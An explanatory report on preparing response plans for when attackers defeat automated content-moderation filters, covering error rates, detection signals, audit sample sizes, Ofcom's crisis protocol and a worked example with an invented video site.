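# Attack response plans for automated content filters: human auditing as the fallback

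## What is an attack response plan, and why would a content filter need one?

An attack response plan is a document that sets out in advance who does what if somebody defeats an automated system. Here, that system is a content filter, software that scores a post, message, listing or image and then blocks it, passes it or refers it to a person. Social networks, marketplaces, mail providers and AI companies all run such filters. The plan covers the days or weeks when the filter is still running but its operators can no longer rely on it.

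Platforms rely heavily on automated filters because of the volume of content. TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, roughly 460 million a day, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), an article on the company's enforcement figures. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, and its automated systems detected 97.4% of those violations. The remaining 2.6% is almost five million videos, which is a great deal of work for people even though it is only about one in every 8,600 videos published.

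### One post, from upload to decision

Suppose a user uploads a clip of a street fight to TikTok. The company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes what happens next. Before the clip appears, software examines its images, audio, title, description and keywords. Part of this is fingerprint matching, in which the software computes a short code from the file and compares it with the codes of material that people have already judged harmful, such as the child sexual abuse images listed by the Internet Watch Foundation. Machine-learning models do the rest, producing a score that estimates how likely the clip is to break a rule.

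According to Meta (2022), one model on Facebook and Instagram predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it, or send it to human reviewers. The filter acts when the model's score is above a threshold, and a platform can set more than one threshold for the same model. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech filters that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one.

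Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the filter removes anything above 0.95 and refers anything else above 0.60 to a moderator. The clip scores 0.70, so a moderator looks at the frames the software has marked, considers the context (it might be a news report or a film rehearsal), and either removes the clip or lets it go up. At 0.97 the filter would have removed the clip, and at 0.40 it would have let it go up, in both cases without anyone looking at it.

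The 0.40 route is the most worrying for a planner. On TikTok, a video that has passed the filter goes to a moderator only if users report it or it gets a high number of views, and both usually happen after an audience has seen it. Harmful content that scores low is therefore published without human review and may never receive any.

### Two kinds of mistake

A miss, or false negative, is harmful content that a filter or a person lets through. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is innocent content that a filter or a person blocks or takes down. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) counts wrongful removals by human reviewers together with those by its automated systems.

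Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more harmful content but also more innocent content, and raising it lets more of both through. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, chose to raise it in January 2025, when he announced that the company's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali). No threshold can prevent both missed harmful content and wrongly caught innocent content unless the model gets better at telling the two apart.

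Published error rates depend heavily on what the company divides by. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This means that about eight or nine actions in every hundred were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in the second half of 2025 at less than 0.1% of content. Both figures can be correct because precision is a share of the company's own actions, while the smaller figure is a share of everything that users produced.

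Neither figure includes misses. If an attacker found a way through, precision would barely change, because posts that pass the filter aren't counted. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is even less useful. If four in every thousand videos break the rules, software that passed every video would be 99.6% accurate.

### Audit and review

Human review and human audit are easy to confuse. In human review, people decide what happens to individual items. The moderator who watched the street fight was doing this, and so is anyone who handles a user's report or appeal. In a human audit, people check a sample of content or decisions to learn how well the filter is working.

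The same employee may review and audit clips on the same afternoon, but a review decides what happens to one clip, while an audit produces an estimate about a very large number of clips, nearly all of which nobody has looked at. An audit of a few thousand items might well reveal that a filter is failing, but it would remove almost none of the content that had got through.

The errors an audit can find also depend on where its sample comes from. To measure precision, Meta has people label samples of its enforcement decisions, sometimes with two people on the same item and a third to break ties, and it publishes the result as a range with 95% confidence. This is a reasonable way to estimate wrongful removals, but it cannot find misses, because a missed post produces no enforcement decision to sample. To measure misses, auditors have to sample what remains on the platform and estimate prevalence,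 which is the share of content, or of views, that breaks the rules after filtering.

Prevalence has a weakness too, because it depends on how people label the samples. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that had affected labelling. Meta may well be right, but a successful attack could produce a rise of the same size, and an operator could not tell the two causes apart from the number alone.

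### Error, overload and attack

Filters make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, and regulators expect this. The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Errors can also jump because of an internal fault. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. Engineers address such errors by finding the bug, adjusting the threshold or retraining the model.

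Unlike an attack, an overload can happen without anyone trying to defeat the filter. A war, an election or a mass shooting brings a surge of posts, some of them unlike anything in the filter's training data. The filter may still score posts as well as before, but referrals arrive faster than moderators can clear them. The organisation then needs more time and people, and perhaps some temporary rules. TikTok, for example, reserves the right to take additional, temporary measures in a crisis.

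In a deliberate attack, someone adapts to the filter. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates attacks on AI systems from AI failures because different mechanisms call for different remedies, such as performance testing for failures and security measures for attacks. She also warns that the categories overlap in practice. Attacks and overloads surely overlap too, since anyone who wants to get something past the moderators can use a surge of posts after a shooting as cover.

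Deliberate attacks differ from ordinary filter errors in two ways that matter for planning. First, the misses are concentrated in the content that somebody wanted to get through, so the filter's average miss rate is a poor measure of the damage. A filter that misses 5% of violent videos in general could miss nearly all of those from one determined group. Second, an attacker who notices that posts are disappearing again can try something else, whereas an ordinary bug tends to stay fixed once engineers have repaired it.

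Attackers sometimes want wrongful removals rather than misses. Hoffmann records campaigns on TikTok whose participants exploited the moderation process to get posts by minority creators taken down. She classes these as misuse of the system rather than attacks on it, but they caused wrongful removals. A plan that only has instructions for lowering the threshold would make such a campaign easier.

### Comiter's proposal

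The idea of preparing a response plan for content filters comes from *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy report for the Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School. Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard, defined an "AI attack" as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the report "pretty decent" but pointed out that security researchers call these attacks "adversarial learning", so people searching for Comiter's term would not find the relevant literature (Boston Global Forum, *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center*, 2019).

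Comiter argues for planning by contrasting machine learning with ordinary software. Most security holes in ordinary software come from mistakes and can be patched. The weaknesses of machine-learning systems, he argues, come from the way they learn, by extracting patterns from limited data, so no equivalent patch exists. If he is right, some attacks will succeed however careful the operator has been, so the operator should decide beforehand how to respond.

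Seven years later, the premise looks sound. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori et al., 2026) found that attackers can still cheaply evade current commercial image filters, and advised using such filters as one layer among several. Hoffmann gives similar advice about AI systems in general, which is to assume that attackers will compromise some part of the system and to build in redundancy.

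Comiter placed the response plan inside a larger compliance programme, which he modelled on the security rules for card payments. It has three stages:

- **Planning.** Before deploying a system, the organisation assesses whether AI suits the task at all and reviews how it collects and shares data.
- **Implementation.** It protects the datasets and models that would help an attacker, and watches for intrusions and for signs that someone is preparing an attack.
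- **Mitigation.** It writes response plans for the likeliest attacks and maps which of its systems share data or models, so that staff know at once what else a single compromise affects.

He wanted regulators to require all this for government systems and for high-risk private ones, in which he included content filters. Companies that had made a good-faith effort could expect more lenient treatment after an attack.

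The planning stage centers on what Comiter calls an AI suitability test. It covers the value the system adds, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether there are alternatives. The result can fall anywhere between full automation and no AI, with various degrees of human oversight in the middle.

His worked example is a filter for extremist content on a social network. He judges it valuable and vulnerable to attack. He rates the damage from an attack as low, arguing that a defeated filter leaves the network no worse off than having no filter. He sees no real alternative, since perhaps only AI can operate at the scale of a large network. The filter passes the test, provided the network also prepares for attacks.

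Comiter gives people two roles in those preparations. In his worked example, the network runs periodic manual audits to detect successful attacks, then increases human review of the material the compromised filter was screening. Later, in his advice on response plans, he tells sites that depend on filtering to plan for other methods, "such as human-based content auditing, to filter content". He cites the 2019 Christchurch shooting video, some copies of which Facebook's automatic systems failed to stop at upload. The "auditing" in that quotation means review, because people would be doing the filtering themselves.

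The phrase "human auditing as the fallback" is slightly inaccurate, and a reader who took it literally could prepare for the wrong job. Audits have to run all the time to detect attacks, so their cost is fairly steady. Extra review begins only after someone has noticed a problem, and the amount depends on how much material is under suspicion. An organisation with a good audit team can detect a problem, but it still needs staff for the extra review.

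The plan is also in tension with the test, since the filter passes the test largely because people cannot handle the volume, yet under the plan people must handle part of it. Comiter can fairly reply that he asks for more review only of the material the compromised filter covered, if the attack is narrow. But if the compromised filter is the main one on a large platform, that material could be nearly everything.

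How far the reply holds depends on numbers, and Comiter gives none for the human side. He does not say how large an audit sample should be, how often to draw one, how many reviewers a network should have available, or what they would cost. He also offers no evidence on how accurately people judge content that has already fooled a filter.

In 2019, Comiter could assume that large platforms would keep employing people for this work. That is less certain now. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta keeps people in charge of measuring performance and making the most complex decisions, while more advanced AI takes over a growing part of enforcement. PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* quotes Meta's view that the work better suited to technology includes areas "where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", which is where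 Comiter would have sent more reviewers. Meta is also using AI to help measure prevalence, which is part of the auditors' job.

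## How does an organisation find out that its filter has been defeated?

A defeated filter gives no sign that anything is wrong. If it normally blocks 10,000 posts a day and an attacker gets another 2,000 past it, it still blocks about 10,000, and the 2,000 appear in its log as ordinary posts.

The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that a company found before any user reported them. Like precision, it leaves out misses, as Facebook (2021) acknowledged when it reported a rate of over 97% for hate speech. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, ran a deliberately simple keyword filter over 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They could calculate these figures because people had already labelled every comment, including those the filter passed.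 An operator has no such labels for live content, so it has to rely on indirect signals or pay people to label a sample.

### Scores, near-copies and removal logs

The fastest signals come from data the filter already produces. Software can track the distribution of scores minute by minute without human reviewers, and raise an alarm if, for example, the share of uploads scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 suddenly jumps. In its guidance on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft recommends watching for shifts in classifier confidence and warns that organisations without such monitoring may first hear of a problem from social media or customer complaints.

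A filter's scores can stay flat while its misses rise. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from news sites and ran it on newer ones. Missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 percentage points as a share of all comments, but the share of comments flagged fell by just 0.11 percentage points and the average score barely moved. A separate alarm, which compared the general wording of old and new comments, did not go off either.

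Another test ran a classifier on hate speech that other researchers had collected specifically to be difficult for classifiers. This time the scores gave plenty of warning, as the flagged share rose by 16.5 percentage points while misses rose by 13.1 points. The wording alarm still did not go off.

A shift in scores is therefore a good reason to investigate, but stable scores are only weak evidence that the filter still works. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of detection, because about half of the newer comments were toxic, compared with a fraction of a percent on most platforms. The only monitor that measured misses directly needed labels, which an operator would have to obtain during an attack.

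Repeated near-identical submissions are another quick signal. Software can look for a wave of uploads that closely resemble one another, or that resemble a banned item without quite matching its fingerprint. After the 2019 Christchurch shooting, Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the attacker's video (Rosen, 2019, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*). The company caught some of them by matching their soundtrack.

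Clusters of repeated posts lead reviewers straight to specific items. However, popular jokes and news clips also produce them, and an attacker who posts something only once does not.

Removal logs can also help if they record when the company caught each item. A working filter removes most harmful content before anyone sees it, so a rise in the share of removals that happen after viewing suggests that more is getting past the filter. On YouTube, that share rose from 19.5% in the second quarter of 2019 to 35.3% in the fourth, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Google's log doesn't include the cause, which may not have been an attack. This signal also lags, since it covers only the harmful items that somebody eventually finds.

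### Users, appeals and outside warnings

User reports cost little and can arrive within minutes, but only if someone who objects to the content sees it. Facebook's automatic detection did not flag the Christchurch attacker's live broadcast. The broadcast drew fewer than 200 views while it was live, and Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote that none of those viewers reported it during the broadcast. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The report did not qualify for Facebook's accelerated review of recently ended broadcasts because the user had not reported the video as suicide.

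According to Business Insider, Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, disputed this account, saying he had reported the stream during the attack. If Holt is right, the problem was how Facebook handled reports rather than a lack of them, and a planner should prepare for both problems.

Pinterest compared user reports with its own estimates of prevalence across several policy areas and found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content*). One reason the paper gives is that some users do not report content they went looking for. A spike in reports deserves a quick check, but the reports may themselves be the attack, as in the TikTok campaigns to get minority creators' posts removed.

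Appeals are nearly useless for finding harmful posts that the filter missed. Meta lets people appeal when it removes their content, but someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to complain. A rise in successful appeals can, however, reveal a campaign to cause wrongful removals, or a removal threshold that is now too low. This rise appears later than a spike in reports, because users have to notice the removal and appeal, and then someone has to decide the appeal.

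Police warnings are usually reliable because they identify a particular item, but they may be slow. New Zealand police told ABC News that they received the first call about the shooting at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., as Good Morning America reported. Facebook removed the video within minutes, but by then it had drawn about 4,000 views and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

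Other companies can give a more useful warning to an organisation the attack has not yet reached, but the first one hit gets no such help. ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread* (2019) reported that Facebook had shared 800-odd variants of the video with other members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body.

### How many items must an audit check?

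A random audit of passed content is slower than most of these signals, but it doesn't depend on complaints or on the attacker leaving a pattern.

If a share *p* of the items that pass the filter is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* passed items contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so if 0.1% of passed items are harmful, an auditor needs to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If none of the 3,000 is harmful, the auditor can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 0.1%. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit of this sort.

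Seeing one harmful item does not show that anything has changed, though. If 0.05% is normal for the platform, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one harmful item 78% of the time. The operator usually wants to know whether prevalence has risen from its normal level, *p*₀, to some higher level, *p*₁. The standard approximation is:

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.28√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

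Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of signalling a change, up or down, when there has been none. The 1.28 corresponds to 90% power, a 90% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a doubling from 0.05% to 0.10% takes about 28,500 items. The sample must be this large because harmful items are so rare that it would contain only about 14 normally and 28 after the doubling.

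| What the audit should detect | Items | Hours at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one harmful item at 0.1% prevalence | 3,000 | 25 |
| At least one harmful item at 0.01% prevalence | 30,000 | 250 |
| A rise from 0.05% to 0.20% | about 5,000 | 42 |
| A rise from 0.05% to 0.10% | 28,500 | 237 |
| A rise from 0.005% to 0.010% | 285,000 | 2,370 |

The last three rows assume that the operator knows the normal level well from months of audits. If it has to compare two fresh samples instead, it needs about 63,000 items in each to detect the doubling from 0.05%. This is another reason to audit continuously, although the baseline will include any misses that were already there.

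### Should the sample be of views or of items?

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Pinterest estimate prevalence by sampling views, so an item with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as an item with one. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) justified this by comparing hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes with a piece seen ten times in 30 minutes. The first is far worse, although it was online for less time.

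The two methods can give very different results. If 50 of 100,000 new clips are harmful, prevalence by items is 0.05%. If those 50 clips attract 2% of all views, prevalence by views is 2%, but if nobody watches them, it is zero.

Sampling by views is better at showing that an attack is reaching a large audience but poor at finding material that few people see. The original Christchurch video drew about 4,000 views. On a service with ten billion views a day, a random sample of 100,000 views would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them.

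A marketplace or mail provider has more reason to sample items, since a fraudulent listing or message can seriously harm the one person who reads it. Even a social network might reasonably set aside part of its audit for new uploads, to look for harmful content before it spreads.

### Saving labour by stratifying

Most passed content is harmless, so auditors who check a plain random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless items. Stratified sampling reduces this waste. The operator divides the content into groups, checks a random sample from each, and weights the results by each group's share of the total. Wei and colleagues, who grouped comments by a classifier's score, found that the best arrangement reduced the labelling needed by up to half.

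YouTube uses this method for its Violative View Rate, the percentage of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, reviewed the procedure at Google's request. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives a worked example, with hypothetical violation rates, of how YouTube would divide a daily sample of 4,000 views.

| Group by risk score | Share of all views | Share that breaks the rules | Views sampled |
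|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low | 10% | 0.50% | 828 |
| Middle | 5% | 1.0% | 584 |
| High | 1% | 5.0% | 256 |
| No score yet | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

The true overall rate in this example is 0.20%, and the daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise, so stratifying saves roughly 40% of the work.

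About 24 of the 4,000 sampled views would break the rules, so someone who forgot to weight the groups would report a rate of 0.61%, three times the true rate. Leaving out a group, such as new videos that have no score yet, would also bias the result. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier only makes the method less efficient, provided that people label the sample and the weights are right.

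Stratifying by score can become less useful when the filter is under attack, because the content that gets through may well have low scores, and the operator has cut back its sampling of low-scoring content. Suppose an attack raises the rate in Barnett's lowest-risk group from 0.05% to 0.175%, which takes the overall rate from 0.20% to 0.30%. The standard deviation of the daily estimate rises to 0.082 percentage points, against 0.086 for a plain random sample of the same size. The estimate is still unbiased, but it has lost nearly all the precision gained by stratifying.

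YouTube adjusts its sample sizes every day, based on the previous 90 days of results. Barnett suggested considering a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average may be a poor guide to current rates when they are changing quickly. Even 30 days seems long for detecting attacks, and I expect a guaranteed minimum sample of low-scoring content would be more useful.

Grouping by language can make a much bigger difference. If an attack were confined to a language with 1% of the platform's views and raised prevalence there tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.50%, the platform-wide figure would rise only to 0.0545%. An operator would need a random sample of about 2.7 million to detect that rise. Within the affected language, a sample of 1,100 would have a 90% chance of containing three or more harmful items, which would be unusual at the normal prevalence. Grouping by novelty, such as sampling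 new accounts or recent uploads separately, would work in the same way if the attack were concentrated there.

### How platforms measure prevalence in practice

Published prevalence figures are too slow to serve as an alarm. YouTube samples views daily but publishes a quarterly average, and waits 14 days after the quarter ends so that reviewers can correct mistakes. In the first quarter of 2021 the rate was 0.18%, give or take 0.01 percentage points. A three-day attack that doubled the rate would have raised the quarterly average by about 0.006 points, less than the margin of error.

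The figures also omit some content. YouTube's rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a measure that covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram responsible for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations on Messenger or Instagram Direct, so an attack by private message would not show up in it.

Language models have made daily measurement much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest run a system that samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. A language model labels each sampled item and gives a short reason, using the written policy and a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. The system then weights the results to correct for oversampling popular and risky items. It had been running daily for more than a year when they described it in 2026.

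Selecting items by risk score as well as views made harmful items 6 to 11 times more common in the sample, depending on the policy area. Labels arrive within 24 hours, compared with days or weeks for human review, and cost about 95% less per thousand. In Dobi and colleagues' representative settings, the system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day per policy area and can detect week-on-week changes of 5% to 6.5% with 80% power. Human reviewers spending 30 seconds on each item would need more than 800 hours a day to label 100,000 items.

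Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential, but by the paper's approximation, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day would require a category that accounts for several percent of views. For a category at 0.05% of views, a plain random sample of 100,000 views a day could detect a week-on-week change of about 21%, which is still far better than most human audits could manage.

An attack that fools the filter may also fool the language model, so the daily estimate could stay flat while the attack continues. Pinterest keeps the labelling model separate from its enforcement models and sends a random part of each sample to people. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes also checking the model against a "golden set" of items that experts have labelled. This set can show that the model has got worse at familiar cases, but it may contain nothing like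 the new attack.

The human check is better protection, but its sensitivity depends on how many items people recheck. Detecting a doubling from 0.05% requires 28,500 randomly chosen items, which takes 57 days if people recheck 500 a day.

Pinterest can also estimate prevalence without new labels. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, divide content into buckets by classifier score and use existing labels to estimate prevalence in each bucket. They can then estimate prevalence for any group of users by counting how many of its views fall into each bucket. In about 300 comparisons with direct language-model labelling, the method's 95% confidence interval contained the directly measured figure 92% of the time.

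This method is a clever way to measure experiments, but I would not use it to detect attacks. It assumes that a given score keeps the same meaning, which stops being true when a successful attack gives harmful content the scores of innocent content. Until fresh labels update the buckets, the estimate will understate the amount of harmful content, just as the filter does.

### Where to set the alarm

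An alarm level has to allow for changes not caused by attacks. Meta reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributed the rise to real-world events. Rule changes can have a similar effect. When YouTube tightened its gambling policy in early 2025, its Violative View Rate rose slightly because some videos it had previously allowed now counted as violations.

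Labelling mistakes can also raise the estimated prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly flags one innocent item in a thousand nearly doubles the estimate, unless the operator corrects for these errors.

Pinterest's system compares seven-day averages and alerts an on-call employee when the difference exceeds the smallest change it can reliably detect. Averaging makes the alarm steadier but slower. With an alarm level of 6%, a sudden doubling of prevalence would trigger the alarm after one day, because it would raise the seven-day average by about 14%. A sudden 10% rise would take five days to trigger it.

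After an alert, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential harmful ones to experts. This should distinguish many labelling errors from real changes before anyone adjusts the filter.

The operator also has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. If it tests 20 categories every day and each test has a 2.5% chance of falsely signalling a rise, it will get about 180 false alarms a year, or one every two days. If each takes two people half a day to investigate, the investigations will take around 1,500 hours, most of one employee's working year. Cutting the chance to 0.1% per test would reduce the total to about seven a year, but detecting the doubling from 0.05% to 0.10% would then require about 48,000 items instead of 28,500.

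False alarms may do worse than waste hours. Rosen argues that if Facebook's systems flagged thousands of innocent video-game streams, reviewers could miss the real attack among them. Microsoft advises staff to raise concerns early, on the grounds that an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a delayed one can do a great deal. Both are right about different kinds of alarm. Asking an on-call analyst to check 50 items takes little time, but flooding the review queue or lowering the threshold across the platform uses up much more of reviewers' time.

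Two alarm levels therefore make sense. A score shift, a cluster of near-copies or a modest rise in prevalence would trigger the lower level, and an analyst would then examine a small, targeted sample. The higher level would activate the response plan and would require either a clear statistical rise or confirmation from a second, independent signal. A police warning about a specific video should bypass both levels, since staff can confirm it by watching the video.

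## What should the plan say, step by step?

The fullest official template for a response plan is the *Crisis response protocol* (2026), which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published in June. Ofcom wrote it for public-safety crises, not for every attack that defeats a filter, so an operator that followed it exactly would still have a lot to decide. It shows which parts of a plan a regulator expects in writing, and it records what companies, campaigners and members of the public disliked about the draft.

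### Ofcom's crisis protocol

Ofcom defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that seriously endangers the public in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have resulted from, or to cause, a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content on the service. Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives as examples a livestreamed terrorist attack and the riots that online content fuelled after the 2024 Southport murders.

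The protocol is an internal document, which the company need not publish. According to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026), it should include:

- the indicators the company will use to judge whether a crisis is happening or likely
- how it will monitor those indicators and keep them up to date
- a crisis response team with sufficiently senior people from the relevant departments
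- the systems and processes that will limit the risk from the extra harmful content
- how the company will deploy the team and those systems "as soon as reasonably practicable"

The code has no fixed time limit for responding. The think tank Demos wanted a limit of eight hours, citing research that harmful content peaks in the first hours of a crisis.

The company should analyse its response in writing and correct the protocol when the crisis ends or 90 days after it began, whichever comes first. Under the code, the 90 days run from the start of the crisis, but Ofcom's June statement counts them from the day the company decided there was a crisis. A company that took three weeks to notice would have two possible deadlines three weeks apart, and it should plan for the earlier one.

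The protocol measures are ICU C15, for illegal content, and PCU C11, for content harmful to children. They apply to large services at medium risk of the relevant harms and to services of any size at high risk. The relevant harms are terrorism, hate, foreign interference, and a combined category of harassment, stalking, threats and abuse for ICU C15, and abuse, hate and violent content for PCU C11.

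Under two further measures, ICU C16 and PCU C12, large services at medium or high risk should give the police a dedicated channel for contacting them, but only once the company has determined that a crisis is happening or likely. Yet Ofcom lists information from the police among the indicators for making that judgement, and it estimates that setting up the channel could take one to two days of staff time. During the Christchurch attack, police messaged Facebook 48 minutes after they received the first call. A company would do better to set up and test the channel before a crisis.

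The measures are in force. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running timeline, records that Ofcom issued them on 12 October 2026 and that they took effect on 2 November. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists the previous codes as superseded on the same date.

The measures in the codes are recommendations, however. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* that a company may choose other measures if it can show they work equally well. A company that follows the code counts as having met the corresponding legal duty. Ignoring the code does not in itself make a company liable, but a court must take the code into account where it is relevant.

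### Objections to the measures

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and DSIT describes the support as broad. Several wanted a wider definition to include pandemics and environmental disasters, and some wanted the measures to cover misinformation. Ofcom replied that its codes can cover only illegal content and content harmful to children. It also left out fraud and child sexual abuse, reasoning that these harms are always present and need routine measures.

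This seems to be a correct reading of Ofcom's legal powers. But it means the measures would not apply if someone defeated a marketplace's fraud filter, however much money buyers lost, or if a video site's nudity filter stopped working. A crisis can also happen while every filter is working normally.

Critics also asked how large an increase has to be to count as "significant". Ofcom declined to set a figure because services differ, and said that each company should know its own baseline. Removal counts don't measure how much harmful content the filter misses, so to know its baseline a company needs regular audits of what the filter passes.

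Small services objected to the cost, and some respondents warned of closures. Ofcom answered that harmful content often starts on small services before it spreads to large ones, that only high-risk small services are covered, and that the costs are modest. It expects companies to redeploy their existing moderators. This is its weakest reply for anyone planning to rely on human review, because it assumes that a company has enough moderators and that their usual work can wait.

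Some respondents feared that the government would gain emergency powers that could threaten free expression. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*, points out that Ofcom cannot declare a crisis and that each provider judges the situation on its own service. A minister can direct Ofcom to demand a public statement from a company about a threat. The company should consider that demand when judging whether there is a crisis on its service, but the demand doesn't settle the matter.

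A more serious worry is that companies will remove too much. Ofcom accepts that a company might put speed before accuracy and take down religious, political or journalistic posts. It considers the higher risk of wrongful removals proportionate because crises are rare and may be very dangerous. Even if crises are rare, a reporter's footage of a riot could disappear on the day people most need to see it. A plan can reduce that harm by giving every emergency measure an expiry time and assigning someone to restore wrongly removed posts.

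### What other guidance adds

The EU's Digital Services Act has a wider definition of a crisis. Article 36, which Ofcom quotes, covers a "serious threat to public security or public health", so a pandemic could qualify. The European Commission, not the platform, triggers the crisis response, and it can require the very largest platforms to assess how their services contribute to the crisis and to take proportionate measures for up to three months, with a possible extension. Article 48 adds voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms help draw up and test. The Act's preamble mentions extra resources for content moderation as one possible measure, but platforms decide how to organise human review.

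General guidance on AI incidents has less to do with content, and none of the three documents below is a guide to reviewing individual posts. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that misbehaves. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a playbook in 2025 on sharing information about AI security incidents, which is useful for deciding whom to warn. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has a framework for responding to attacks on AI systems.

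Microsoft recommends putting one person in command, who need not be the deepest technical expert. Staff should prioritize stopping the harm while the investigation runs in parallel. They make repairs in three stages, first blocking known bad material within an hour, then extending the measures to thousands of related items over the next 24 hours, and finally fixing the classifier, which can take longer.

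Microsoft mentions human review mostly as a limitation, warning that in the second stage "manual review cannot keep pace". That is a direct problem for a plan that uses people as the fallback. A partial solution is to have a person judge one clip and use fingerprint matching to apply the decision to its copies. This saves a great deal of work if the attack consists of copies, but almost none if every clip is different.

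Ofcom also treats human review as optional. Its examples of crisis measures include moving or adding moderators and having reviewers search trending content, but a company could meet the code without doing either.

### Scenarios and indicators

Wren, an invented video site, shows how the parts fit together. It has three million monthly users in the UK and 200,000 uploads a day. Its filter removes clips that score above 0.95 and refers those between 0.60 and 0.95 to moderators, who receive about 4,000 referrals a day as well as 1,500 user reports and appeals. The UK rules define a large service as one with more than seven million monthly UK users. Wren is smaller, so the police channel measures do not cover it, and the protocol measures cover it only if it is at high risk of one of the listed harms, but its managers write a plan whether or not they apply.

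They start with the attacks they consider likeliest:

- many altered copies of one violent clip
- a stream of different clips that the filter wrongly scores as harmless
- a livestreamed assault
- a campaign of false reports to get innocent clips removed

For each kind of attack, the planners write down what staff would probably see first, which measures would help and which would make things worse. For instance, lowering the removal threshold might help against violent clips, but during a campaign of false reports, staff would need to stop acting automatically on reports and start restoring clips.

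The managers also follow Comiter's advice to map shared systems, and find that the livestream filter uses the same model as the upload filter. An attack on one would therefore be a reason to check the other at once.

Each indicator then gets an owner, a normal range and a person to call. Wren already monitors scores, near-copies, user reports and audit results. It adds three indicators from Ofcom's examples: news coverage, warnings from other services and information from specialist charities.

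Two of Microsoft's warnings also apply here. If the incident form has no category for a new kind of harm, staff will file it under "other" and may miss the pattern. Investigators may be unable to establish what users saw if the system keeps few logs, for good privacy reasons. Wren's lawyers and engineers agree beforehand which records staff may preserve during an incident and for how long.

### Who may declare an incident?

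Anyone at Wren, including contract moderators, can raise a concern. The duty analyst investigates it, and the duty manager, who is on call day and night, can declare an incident without senior approval. If only an executive could do this, the plan would fail whenever the executive couldn't be reached at night.

An incident commander then takes charge. At Wren this is the head of trust and safety or a named deputy. The rest of the team is an engineer who can change the thresholds, the moderators' shift lead, a policy specialist, a lawyer and a press officer, each with a deputy. For comparison, Ofcom assumes a team of one for a small service and five to ten for a large one.

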